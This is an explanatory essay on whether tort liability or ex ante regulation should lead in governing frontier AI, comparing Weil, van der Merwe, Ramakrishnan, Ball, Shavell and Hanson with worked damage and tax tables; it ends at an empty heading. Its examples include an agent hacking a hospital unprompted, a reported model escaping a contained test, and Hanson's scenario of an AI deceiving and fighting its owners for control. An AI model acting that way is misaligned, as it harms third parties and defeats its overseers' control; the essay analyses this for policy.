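# Should Liability Come First in Governing Frontier AI? The Proposals and Their Critics

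## Tort law, regulation and the question of which should come first

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for money from whoever wrongfully or dangerously harmed them. A driver who runs over a pedestrian or a factory owner who poisons a neighbour's well may have committed a tort. Legal scholars, mostly in the United States, disagree about how large a role tort law should play in governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train. These models can hurt people who never bought or used them. A government that wants the companies to be careful can make them pay after harm happens, or it can set and enforce safety rules beforehand, which lawyers call ex ante regulation. Most people in the debate want some of both, but they argue about which governments should rely on more.

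A hypothetical case shows how each would work. A company develops and sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself. A small debt-collection firm instructs the agent to find out which debtors can afford to pay. Nobody instructs it to break the law, but it breaks into a hospital's computers to read the billing records and, in the process, disables the system nurses use to check when to give drugs. One patient misses a dose of blood thinner and has a stroke. The harm from the patient's injury and the ruined equipment totals $10 million.

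In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined a user asking a model to make money and the model hacking into bank accounts to do it. Part of this scenario happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test and hacked another company's database. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) cites the incident in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

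### What the hospital must prove

The usual ground for a tort suit is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that four things are each more likely than not to be true: the defendant owed a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and there was real damage.

The hospital should have little trouble establishing duty. Everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so it does not matter that the hospital never dealt with the developer. But as Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. The patient who had the stroke is therefore well placed to sue, while a pharmacy next door whose only loss was three days' trade probably is not.

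Breach is harder to prove, because the hospital has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one didn't. Courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, and they judge conduct against reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. For that reason, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, already has some legal force.

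The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the hospital could not push the point very far. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he observes that when someone hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. On that view, the hospital could complain that the developer skipped a standard test for unprompted hacking, but not that it released an agent nobody fully understands. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful. They find it plausible that existing law already makes the developer liable in a case like this one, at least if the misbehaviour was foreseeable. There is too little case law on general-purpose models to say who is right.

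The hospital must then prove causation, by tracing the break-in to this agent and showing that the missing precaution would have prevented it. The developer will blame the debt-collection firm, and perhaps the hospital's own out-of-date software. If a criminal had ordered the break-in, the developer could also argue that the criminal's act broke the chain between its own carelessness and the harm. That argument tends to succeed in US courts when the misuse was unforeseeable.

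The damage in this case is clear. But if the hospital's firewall had blocked the agent, there would have been no damage to sue over, however dangerous the agent was.

### Other rules, and the money at stake

Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove breach, because the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger are the usual examples. Weil wants courts to add the training and release of frontier models, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to lengthen the list.

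Products liability covers harm from defective products. Some of its rules are strict, and others resemble negligence. If a court counted the agent as a product, the hospital could argue that an agent which hacks strangers unprompted is defective. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even a favourable ruling would leave gaps, because products liability applies only to products that someone has sold or distributed. If the same agent had escaped from the developer's own laboratory, the hospital would again have to rely on negligence.

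Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's tort, as an employer pays when an employee crashes the company van. The hospital could use it in the ordinary way if a careless engineer at the developer caused the break-in. Some scholars would also treat the AI agent itself like an employee, but Ramakrishnan thinks this idea runs into serious difficulties. One is that an agent is not a legal person, so unless courts or legislatures change the law, it commits no tort for the developer to answer for. A 2025 California statute does, however, stop defendants from arguing as a defense that the AI acted autonomously.

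If the hospital and the patient win, they receive compensatory damages to cover their losses, a total of $10 million. A court can also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. Under present doctrine these require malice or recklessness, so the plaintiffs would need evidence such as an email showing that executives knew about the hacking and released the agent anyway.

### How the prospect of paying changes conduct

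Damages cannot undo an injury such as a stroke, so the case for using liability to govern AI depends on what developers do beforehand, when they expect that they might have to pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell sets out the standard model in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), in which the best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* is the harm an accident does.

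In a numerical example based on the hospital case, *h* is $10 million. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of such a break-in each year if the developer does nothing, 2 per cent if it installs a $300,000 containment system, and 1 per cent if it installs an $800,000 one.

| Spending on care | Chance of break-in | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $300,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $500,000 |
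| $800,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $900,000 |

The $300,000 system is best for society. Under strict liability the developer picks that system because it bears the total cost. Under negligence it picks the same one if courts treat that system as reasonable care, because after installing it the developer owes nothing even if a break-in happens. The remaining $200,000 of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence. A judge needs to know only the harm to apply strict liability, but needs something like the whole table to apply negligence well.

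A regulator would use the same table, but before any harm occurred. It could require the $300,000 system by rule, or refuse a licence until the developer installed it, and it could fine a developer that ignored the rule even if no hospital was ever harmed. If it misjudged the figures, it might require the $800,000 system, or no system at all.

### Shavell's four considerations

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that affect whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, each of the four gives some reason to favor liability and some reason to favor regulation.

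Liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because it lets the companies choose the precautions. AI developers know their own models far better than any agency does, but even they understand them poorly, and Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason not to investigate further.

Ability to pay matters because a company cannot lose more than it has. A leading developer could pay for the hospital many times over, but not for a million deaths. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

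The chance of escaping suit also weakens the incentive. If victims can trace only one break-in in four to its source, the developer expects to pay for a quarter of the harm it does, unless courts multiply the damages by four. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects AI harms to be fairly concentrated and traceable, far more so than those of climate change. As a counterexample, van der Merwe and colleagues describe a thief who uses a model to steal the bank login of a victim who never learns that AI was involved.

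The liability system has administrative costs only when someone is hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. And because so few companies work at the frontier, the state could monitor them without a huge new bureaucracy, as Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

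Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Frontier AI belongs partly in each group, because the same model might contribute to either kind of harm. The hospital break-in resembles an ordinary accident, while helping someone make a biological weapon is much closer to the hazards Shavell would regulate.

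In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. His result does not establish how much of each to use for AI, which is the subject of the present disagreement.

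### Tort law as the US default

In the United States, judges make most tort law, state by state. It covers new activities without any legislature having to act, though legislatures can change it by statute. Frontier developers already owe the general duty of care. Ramakrishnan writes that, as of 2026, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them, and that it will largely govern frontier AI until the country has more than its present "anemic" regulation. But California and New York now require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers.

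Dean Ball, a policy researcher who favors tort law much less, agrees in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) that AI is not exempt from it just because it is software. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he points out that software companies have mostly avoided tort suits in practice. AI companies may not avoid them. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a suit go forward against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones.

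If the law doesn't change, liability for frontier AI models will still exist under negligence law, which courts have barely begun to apply to them. Only a court or legislature can expand or reduce that liability.

### From main tool to narrow exception

The positions in this debate differ in degree, by how much they would rely on liability to govern frontier AI. Which liability rule is best is a separate question. In *Untangling AI Liability*, for example, Abraham and Sharkey would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special statutes to different uses of AI and different harms. Someone could accept that approach while holding almost any view on how much to rely on liability.

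Weil is at one end of the debate and would make liability the main tool. He would hold the developer strictly liable for the hospital's losses, and add punitive damages if the break-in showed that the agent could easily have caused a catastrophe. He would also have legislatures require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer unable to buy cover or set aside enough capital could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this insurance requirement is something of a hybrid of liability and regulation. He would fill the remaining gaps with subsidies for safety research and perhaps direct rules for openly released models.

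He was answering van der Merwe and colleagues, who think liability should fill the gaps left by regulation. If forced to choose between the two, they would probably take regulation. Until it arrives, they want tort law to hold careless developers to account, and afterwards to reinforce the rules. A developer that had ignored a required containment test would then face both a regulator's penalty and a lawsuit from the hospital, which could use the violation as evidence of negligence. Ramakrishnan's later article keeps to this view, defending negligence as the best foundation for AI tort law while still treating ex ante regulation as urgent.

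Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer for a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse. In the hospital case, nobody misused the agent, so even a certified developer would apparently still have to face the hospital in court. The protection would apply if the debt collectors had ordered the break-in.

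Those most opposed to broad liability include Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, who favours a federal moratorium on state rules. According to a reply by LawAI, a legal research institute, he argues that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers, that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. LawAI objects that he understates the limits of federal regulation. Ball's historical essay gives Frazier's side some support. Ball considers the great expansion of US product liability in the mid-twentieth century a failure that raised insurance costs and drove some vaccine makers out of the market, though he concedes that the evidence on how many lives it saved is mixed.

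## The argument for making liability the main tool

Gabriel Weil has argued for putting liability first in essays and interviews since 2024. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), published in October, he was still calling for changes that would make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems. His case has four premises:

1. Frontier AI creates a large externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Developers and their customers take most of the gains, while third parties bear much of the risk.
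2. Making developers pay for the harm they can expect to cause corrects this problem directly.
3. Developers know more than regulators about the risks and the possible precautions, so they should choose the precautions.
4. What a developer expects to pay grows with the danger it creates, and nobody has to write a rule in advance.

### Gains for some, risks for others

A customer whose AI agent wipes her files can demand a refund or take her business elsewhere. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil accepts that this pressure gives companies some reason to protect their own users. The hospital in the earlier example never bought the agent, so it had no such leverage over the developer. Without legal pressure, Weil expects developers to spend too little on protecting such outsiders.

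Weil gives an extreme case in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company has a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the expected loss is $80 billion. The bet is bad for the world on these figures, which leave out future generations and any benefit to customers. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and its shareholders should want to take the bet.

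Few people in this debate deny that the externality exists. They disagree about the remedy.

### Why paying for harm should help

The textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates the externality. A developer that expected to bear the whole $80 billion would refuse the bet or look for a way to reduce the risk first. If better tools for inspecting the inside of models were six months away, Weil would want the developer to wait for them.

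Liability gives developers the right incentive only if the damages they can expect to pay roughly match the harm they can expect to cause. Weil thinks juries can make sizeable errors in individual awards without spoiling that incentive, as long as awards aren't consistently too high or too low.

The economist Joshua Gans has found a situation where making an AI provider pay for the full harm would be a mistake, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026). In his model, a provider sells the same AI to ordinary businesses, to attackers and to the people defending against them. Victims who expect compensation defend themselves less, and the attackers' profits rise. When one company controls the market and access to cybersecurity is fixed, Gans finds that partial liability can be worthwhile but full liability never is, provided the AI is worth supplying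 at all. His model concerns deliberate attacks, so it would apply to the hospital case only if somebody had ordered the break-in.

### Who should choose the precautions

Making developers pay for harm leaves them to decide how to prevent it. Weil thinks they should make that decision because they have most of the expertise, and governments will struggle to hire it away. On AXRP, he conceded that the host, Daniel Filan, might know better than the companies, but added, "I don't think Congress knows better."

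He thinks nobody, including developers, knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and he counts this in favour of strict liability. A regulator can order every company to run an existing test, but has little power to make them invent a better one. A company that must pay for accidents no matter what precautions it took has a reason to keep looking for better ones.

Developers may still prefer not to investigate risks, as Ramakrishnan fears. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already raised this problem for negligence, since an internal risk report can help a plaintiff prove carelessness. They suggested strict liability as one possible solution. Weil favours strict liability, but he also wants juries to base punitive damages on the catastrophic risk that a developer should have known it was taking. An internal report would be evidence of what the developer should have known, so developers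 would still have some reason not to investigate.

The expected bill also changes when the technology does. Suppose the company behind the hospital break-in releases a new agent that is six times as likely to cause one. With the $300,000 containment system, the yearly chance of a break-in rises from 2 to 12 per cent, and the system plus expected damages now cost $1.5 million. With the $800,000 system, the total is $1.4 million. A strictly liable developer that understands its new agent will therefore upgrade. A regulator who had written the cheaper system into a rule would have to notice the change and then revise the rule.

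Weil has a similar complaint about approval systems like the one for prescription drugs. He thinks they give a company little reason to keep improving safety after it gets approval. He also argues that because companies would pay for injuries that actually occur, officials need not agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is.

### The exchange with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung

The two sides set out their disagreement in 2024 in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept more of Weil's argument than their conclusion suggests. They agree that companies have much more information than regulators, and that courts can adapt case by case when rules fall behind. They add that an industry may find it harder to lobby many courts in many states than a single agency. But they would still limit tort law to filling gaps, because they doubt it would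 make developers pay for enough of the harm.

One of their worries is that tort law is slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle, so judges get few chances to say what the law requires. Weil agrees that court rulings alone may come too slowly. He wants legislatures to enact strict liability and punitive damages, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and a statute can create that expectation before the first accident. Courts have no comparable way to announce their policies, as he points out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. This is a good answer, but it gives up much of tort law's practical appeal, which is that it applies without new legislation. Weil's version needs legislation almost as much as a regulatory agency would.

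Companies may also misjudge the risk. If five developers are considering similar systems, the one with the lowest estimate of the risk will be the most eager to release, and the threat of damages will hardly slow it down because it doesn't expect an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues would require all five to take certain precautions, whatever each believes. Weil would make all five buy insurance, so that a more cautious outsider has to accept the estimate too. Under either plan the developer no longer decides alone, which is in slight tension with the premise that developers know best.

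Van der Merwe and colleagues also doubt that judges and juries have the technical knowledge to tell whether a developer took reasonable care, or even whether an AI system caused the injury. Weil replies that under strict liability a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. It would still have to decide what caused the injury, and Weil says little about this except that he expects AI harms to be traceable, "though not perfectly so". He admits that estimating catastrophic risk for punitive damages would be a formidable problem. But a jury would make its estimate after a system had failed in a particular way, whereas a regulator has to make a similar estimate earlier and with less evidence.

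Critics also fear that strict liability would deter useful AI, since developers capture only part of the benefit they create. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits directly, through grants or prizes, than excuse developers from paying for harm. He also thinks regulation would suppress at least as much innovation for the same gain in safety, because officials are bound to make some rules too strict and others too lax. For harms too large for developers to pay for, he proposes punitive damages after near misses. He concedes that tort law can't handle election interference and political disinformation.

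Weil's last objection is to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what nuclear operators had to pay after an accident and made them insure up to the limit. He treats the Act as a model his opponents proposed for AI, although they mentioned it mainly to show that legislatures can reshape liability. His reasoning is still useful. A cap can make sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but if it is meant to prevent catastrophes, developers most need to bear the risk above the cap.

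Neither side offers data on what share of AI harm would end in payment, and much of their dispute turns on it.

### Why not tax the risk instead?

A Pigouvian tax, or a tax on an externality, could make developers pay for risk without waiting for an accident. Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, but he thinks AI is a different sort of problem, partly because its harms should be easier to trace. Another reason is that each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it comes from, but two models of the same size may carry very different risks, and a tax on size would treat them alike.

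Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, worked out when a tax does better than liability and when it does worse. In his model, an injurer chooses how much of a risky activity to do, *x*, which brings it a benefit *b*(*x*) and causes expected harm *y* per unit. At the best level of activity, the marginal benefit equals *y*. The state cannot observe each injurer's *y*, so it sets a single tax per unit equal to the average *y*. Under liability, an injurer who is sued pays for the harm it caused, but victims sue only with probability *p*, so the injurer acts as if the expected harm per unit were *py*.

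Suppose two developers each decide how many copies of an agent to run. Another thousand copies are worth $10 million when none are running, and $1 million less for each thousand already running. The careful developer's agents cause $1 million of expected harm per thousand copies, and the careless developer's cause $9 million. The tax equals the average, $5 million per thousand copies.

| Rule | Copies run by careful developer | Copies run by careless developer | Loss to society compared with the ideal |
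|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9,000 | 1,000 | $0 |
| Tax at the average | 5,000 | 5,000 | $16 million |
| Liability, all victims sue | 9,000 | 1,000 | $0 |
| Liability, half sue | 9,500 | 5,500 | $10.25 million |
| Liability, a quarter sue | 9,750 | 7,750 | $23.1 million |

Liability works better than the tax here whenever more than about 38 per cent of the harm leads to a suit. The threshold would be higher if the two developers were more alike, because a single tax would then fit both better.

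Shavell also noted that a tax based only on the number of copies gives the developer no reason to take precautions such as installing a containment system, because the tax stays the same either way. Liability does give the developer a reason, but too weak a one when some victims never sue. He concluded that the best policy imposes full liability and adds a tax only to make up for the harm for which no one sues.

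To set a separate tax for each model, officials would have to estimate its danger before it had hurt anyone. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favour AI taxes for several purposes but call the probability and expected harm of AI catastrophes "inherently speculative".

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, thinks the government could get a usable estimate of the risk. He would charge developers a fee for each large training run, and in return the government would cover disasters too big to insure. To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves, and score their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that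 most of the others are honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber them, and he might ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

For the worst risks, a tax has an advantage over liability. If an AI system had a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people, and each life were valued at $10 million, the judgment after the disaster would be $10 trillion, which no developer could pay. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $100 million, which a leading developer could pay. Shavell noted the general point but did not include inability to pay in his model, so his result supports liability for ordinary accidents but does not settle whether it is better than a tax for catastrophes.

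Weil's plan also needs risk estimates for catastrophes. Weil acknowledges that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a model could do before setting its insurance requirement. Juries would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe when setting punitive damages. Liability avoids the need for an official risk estimate only when the harm is small enough to pay for.

### What Weil concedes

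In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil first concedes that liability is a poor way to supply public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them. His main example is safety research, because a company that makes a discovery can't easily stop its rivals from using it. Suppose ten developers each expect to pay $20 million in damages for agents that escape containment, and a $50 million research project would halve those damages. The project would save them $100 million in total, but each would save only $10 million, so none would fund it alone. The same is true of shared defences, such as repairs to free software that hospitals everywhere use.

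Liability still helps somewhat, since without it the project would save the developers no money. Trout observes that it also means a few developers have to coordinate, rather than countless potential victims. He would spend the fees on matching developers' contributions to research, with more generous matching for projects that many of them support. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. The gap is serious for Weil's argument, because if nobody yet knows how to make powerful AI safe, new research may be the most valuable precaution available, and liability rewards a developer only to the extent that the research reduces the damages it would itself owe.

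Some contributions to risk are also too indirect for a lawsuit. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and begin to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta has made the accident more likely, but Weil sees no plausible way to hold it liable. He is therefore open to direct rules for openly released models.

Weil also does not expect liability to do much to restrain governments, which are often immune from suit and whose officials care more about politics than about damages. If a government nationalised the leading companies, liability would lose most of its force. Developers might also move abroad, where victims could struggle to collect. Weil points out that both problems would weaken most domestic regulation as well. He makes a further exception for theft by foreign states, because a company may be unable to prevent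 it however much it stands to lose. There he would accept some prescriptive rules, together with government help on security.

### The premise that carries the most weight

Weil's case depends most on the premise that developers can be made to pay for the harm they should expect to cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that there is an externality and agree with much of what he says about knowledge. A developer's expected liability can grow with the danger only if the developer actually pays more for more dangerous conduct.

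The premise can hold even if much of the harm goes unpaid. If victims recovered half of every kind of loss, a more dangerous system would still cost its developer more, and courts could in principle double the awards. The premise fails if the unpaid share rises with the danger. Suppose, in the example of the two developers, that the careful one pays for all of its harm and the careless one pays for only a ninth, because victims can't trace the harm to it or because it owes them more than it has. Both would then expect to pay $1 million per thousand copies. Like a flat tax, liability would fail to distinguish between them, and it would charge the careless developer far too little.

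That could happen if catastrophes tended to occur without smaller accidents first, or if courts refused to award damages for near-disasters. Even then, regulation would be the better main tool only if officials could judge the risks well enough to write useful rules, and Weil doubts they can.

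## Liability when people disagree about how large the risk is

Estimates of the danger from frontier AI vary widely. In the 2024 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan said that many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10 per cent, while Weil named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who doesn't really believe in the risk. Weil argues that liability suits a divided public because it costs developers little if the danger is small and a great deal if it is large. If he is right, people who disagree about the risk could still support the same policy.

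### Hanson's proposal for runaway AI

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system that is supposed to improve itself finds a huge, secret innovation and rapidly becomes far more capable. Its values change along the way, its owners notice nothing until it can resist them, and it eventually kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He looked for a rule that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and little harm if it was low.

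Hanson reasoned that a full foom needs so many things to go wrong together that there should be many near misses for every catastrophe. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the ability to do much damage. Developers who had to pay heavily for such events would work to prevent them, which would also make the catastrophe less likely. He would make the liability strict, because it is hard to judge what proper care against foom is, and would require insurance where the harm might exceed the developer's wealth.

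He proposed a formula for the damages, *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>. *H* is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose *M* and *F*. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, agency, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in values, a fight with the owners for control, and theft of other people's property. In the $10 million hospital case, suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. If the program's agency and wide scope were the only conditions that contributed, *N* would be 2 and the developer would owe $44 million. If the program had also deceived its owners and fought them for control, *N* would be 4 and the developer would owe $176 million.

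Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide. His comment is some evidence that the scheme can appeal to both sides, although no single government can apply it worldwide.

Hanson hoped that people who accepted the scheme could then argue only about *M* and *F*. But much of the original disagreement would remain, since someone who expects foom will want a much higher *F* than someone who doesn't. A sceptic might accept a high *F* if most of the eight conditions seemed unlikely ever to occur, but that is harder to believe now. Ramakrishnan describes current models as increasingly able to carry out complex plans in many different fields, so agency and wide scope are becoming ordinary features of commercial products. With *F* at 2, those two features would quadruple the bill for any accident they contributed to, even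 if foom were impossible.

### Why rules and pauses need more agreement

Weil rejects Hanson's formula as fairly arbitrary but makes the same general argument. A licensing system or a pause on training imposes its costs at the start, whether or not the danger is real, so, as Weil points out, a legislature must first agree that the danger justifies them. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, adds that liability can create incentives that depend on "disputed risks actually materializing".

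Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and removes the risk of a $100 billion harm, and the developer could pay for that harm in full. A worried legislator puts the chance of the harm at 5 per cent, so she expects $5 billion of harm and wants to require the precaution. Her sceptical colleague puts it at 0.01 per cent, expects $10 million of harm, and thinks the requirement would be a waste.

Two legislators who disagree about the size of the risk could still both vote for strict liability. The worried legislator would expect the developer to face average damages of $5 billion, while the sceptic would expect an average of $10 million, all of it for losses that actually occurred.

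### Whose estimate counts

The developer will act on its own estimate of the risk, not on either legislator's. It will compare the $200 million cost of the precaution with the damages it expects to pay. The two are equal when it puts the risk at 0.2 per cent, because 0.2 per cent of $100 billion is $200 million. A developer will therefore buy the precaution if it believes the risk is 5 per cent but not if it believes the risk is 0.01 per cent, whatever the true risk is.

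The next table shows how much each policy would cost society, on average, compared with the better choice.

| True risk | Rule requiring the precaution | No rule and no liability | Liability, developer believes 5% | Liability, developer believes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $4.8 billion | $0 | $4.8 billion |
| 0.01% | $190 million | $0 | $190 million | $0 |

Liability has the same effect on safety as the rule if the developer is worried, and no effect if it isn't. The worried legislator should therefore accept liability instead of the rule only if she thinks the developer, or somebody with power over it, shares enough of her worry. Filan similarly told Weil that he thought the case for regulation was most persuasive if the labs don't know what they are doing but the regulator does, and that liability made more sense if everyone is about equally ignorant.

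There are reasons to expect developers to underestimate the risk. One is the selection effect that van der Merwe and colleagues described, in which the companies most eager to release are those with the lowest estimates of the risk. Another comes from experiments on gambles with unknown odds, which Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016) discuss in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*. Most people avoid such gambles, but they are most likely to seek them out when the gamble involves losses or very unlikely events, and a major accident is both. Those experiments tested individuals, and Ramakrishnan thinks that sophisticated companies respond more rationally to incentives, but a company that responds rationally may still be relying on a wrong estimate of the risk.

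Franzoni (2024), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, models this formally. Under strict liability, the injurer chooses the level of care *x* that minimises *c*(*x*) + *p*<sub>I</sub>(*x*)*d*, where *c*(*x*) is the cost of care, *p*<sub>I</sub>(*x*) is the injurer's estimate of the probability of harm, and *d* is the damages. The victim's estimate does not appear in the formula. If injurers are consistently more optimistic than victims, Franzoni finds that the best rule is strict liability with damages greater than the harm.

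The developer that believes the risk is 0.01 per cent would find the precaution worth buying only if damages reached $2 trillion, or 20 times the harm. Few if any developers could pay that. A court would also need its own estimate of the risk to know how far off the developer's was. Franzoni himself warns that damages far above the harm might lead to spending on precautions that even the most optimistic view of their benefits could not justify.

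Negligence may work better than strict liability when injurers are optimistic about the risk. In *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, Teitelbaum (2007) modelled injurers who don't know the odds of an accident, and found that negligence was less sensitive than strict liability to how they reacted to that uncertainty. Chakravarty and Kelsey reached a similar result when victims could also take care. This is because an injurer who takes the required care escapes liability under negligence.

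Suppose the $200 million precaution only halves the risk. Under strict liability, the developer still has to pay if the remaining risk leads to harm, so it buys the precaution only if it estimates the original risk at more than 0.4 per cent. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, buying it removes all the liability, so the developer buys it if its estimate is above 0.2 per cent. Negligence has this advantage only if the court forms its own view of the risk when deciding what care was reasonable, and a very optimistic developer would skip the precaution under either rule. Still, the result is awkward for Weil, because strict liability, the rule he prefers, depends more on the developer's own estimate.

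### Insurers and investors as a second opinion

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with overconfident developers. Suppose an insurer puts the risk at 1 per cent. To cover the whole $100 billion, it would charge at least $1 billion without the precaution and much less with it. The developer would then buy the precaution to save on the premium, even if it thought the insurer's estimate was far too high.

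This works only if the insurer covers enough of the harm. As Weil understood it in 2024, policies topped out at around $10 billion. If the insurer covered only the first $10 billion and still put the risk at 1 per cent, it would charge about $100 million. The developer, using its own estimate of 0.01 per cent, would add $9 million in expected liability for the other $90 billion. The total of $109 million is less than the $200 million cost of the precaution, so the developer would not buy it. The insurer would have to put the risk at nearly 2 per cent to change that decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the advocacy group's model bill, warns of failures too large for any insurer to absorb. The insurer's opinion of the risk of such failures would have little influence on the developer.

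The insurer's estimate may also not be very independent. Ramakrishnan worries that plaintiffs will struggle to find expert witnesses, because many outside specialists used to work for the leading labs and may still own shares in them. Insurers would have to hire from much the same group. They would also need to check that the developer had taken the precaution, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that some scholars think insurers monitor their customers less well than is often claimed.

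Weil would allow investors to put up capital in place of an insurance policy, and they would also have a reason to check the developer's claims. But the investors most willing to put up the capital may be those who share the developer's optimism.

A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, gives rough odds for what might happen if countries agreed to make insurance compulsory. The writer sees a 20 per cent chance that developers would proceed at full speed anyway, which is more likely if they can insure themselves. The most likely outcome, at 55 per cent, is a leaky ban, in which developers postpone risky training, perhaps giving safety researchers one to five extra years, while more reckless companies find ways around the requirement. The writer gives only a 10 per cent chance to the hoped-for result, in which insurers at first ask more than $10 billion for a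 policy and later sell several at $3 billion as safety research advances.

These numbers are guesses, but the leaky ban is a problem for the claim that liability costs little if the risk is small. A delay of several years could be very expensive, and insurers' worries would cause it whether or not they were justified.

### The estimate that juries would have to make

Punitive damages for near misses would bring the dispute about the size of the risk into court, because juries would need an estimate of it to set the award. Suppose a system does $5 million of damage in a way that suggests it could have done $100 billion. An expert who thinks the risk of the larger harm was 5 per cent at release would support an extra award of $5 billion, while one who thinks it was 0.01 per cent would support $10 million.

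According to Weil, the average award is what matters. If half of all juries believed one expert and half believed the other, a developer would expect an award of about $2.5 billion after such an accident. Near-miss awards therefore partly correct for overconfidence, because even a developer that dismissed the catastrophic risk would have a reason to avoid the accident if it thought the accident was likely enough.

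They do so by replacing the developer's estimate with the jury's, and a sceptic has good reason to object. If the true risk was 0.01 per cent, the average award would be about 250 times too high. The sceptic would then be paying for other people's fears after all, though only if an accident happened.

Weil points out that every policy for reducing AI risk, including subsidies, rests on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a regulator who writes safety rules must also know which precautions work. This is a good argument that liability needs less knowledge than regulation, but not that liability can work without any agreement about the risk.

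### Lawsuits over safe systems

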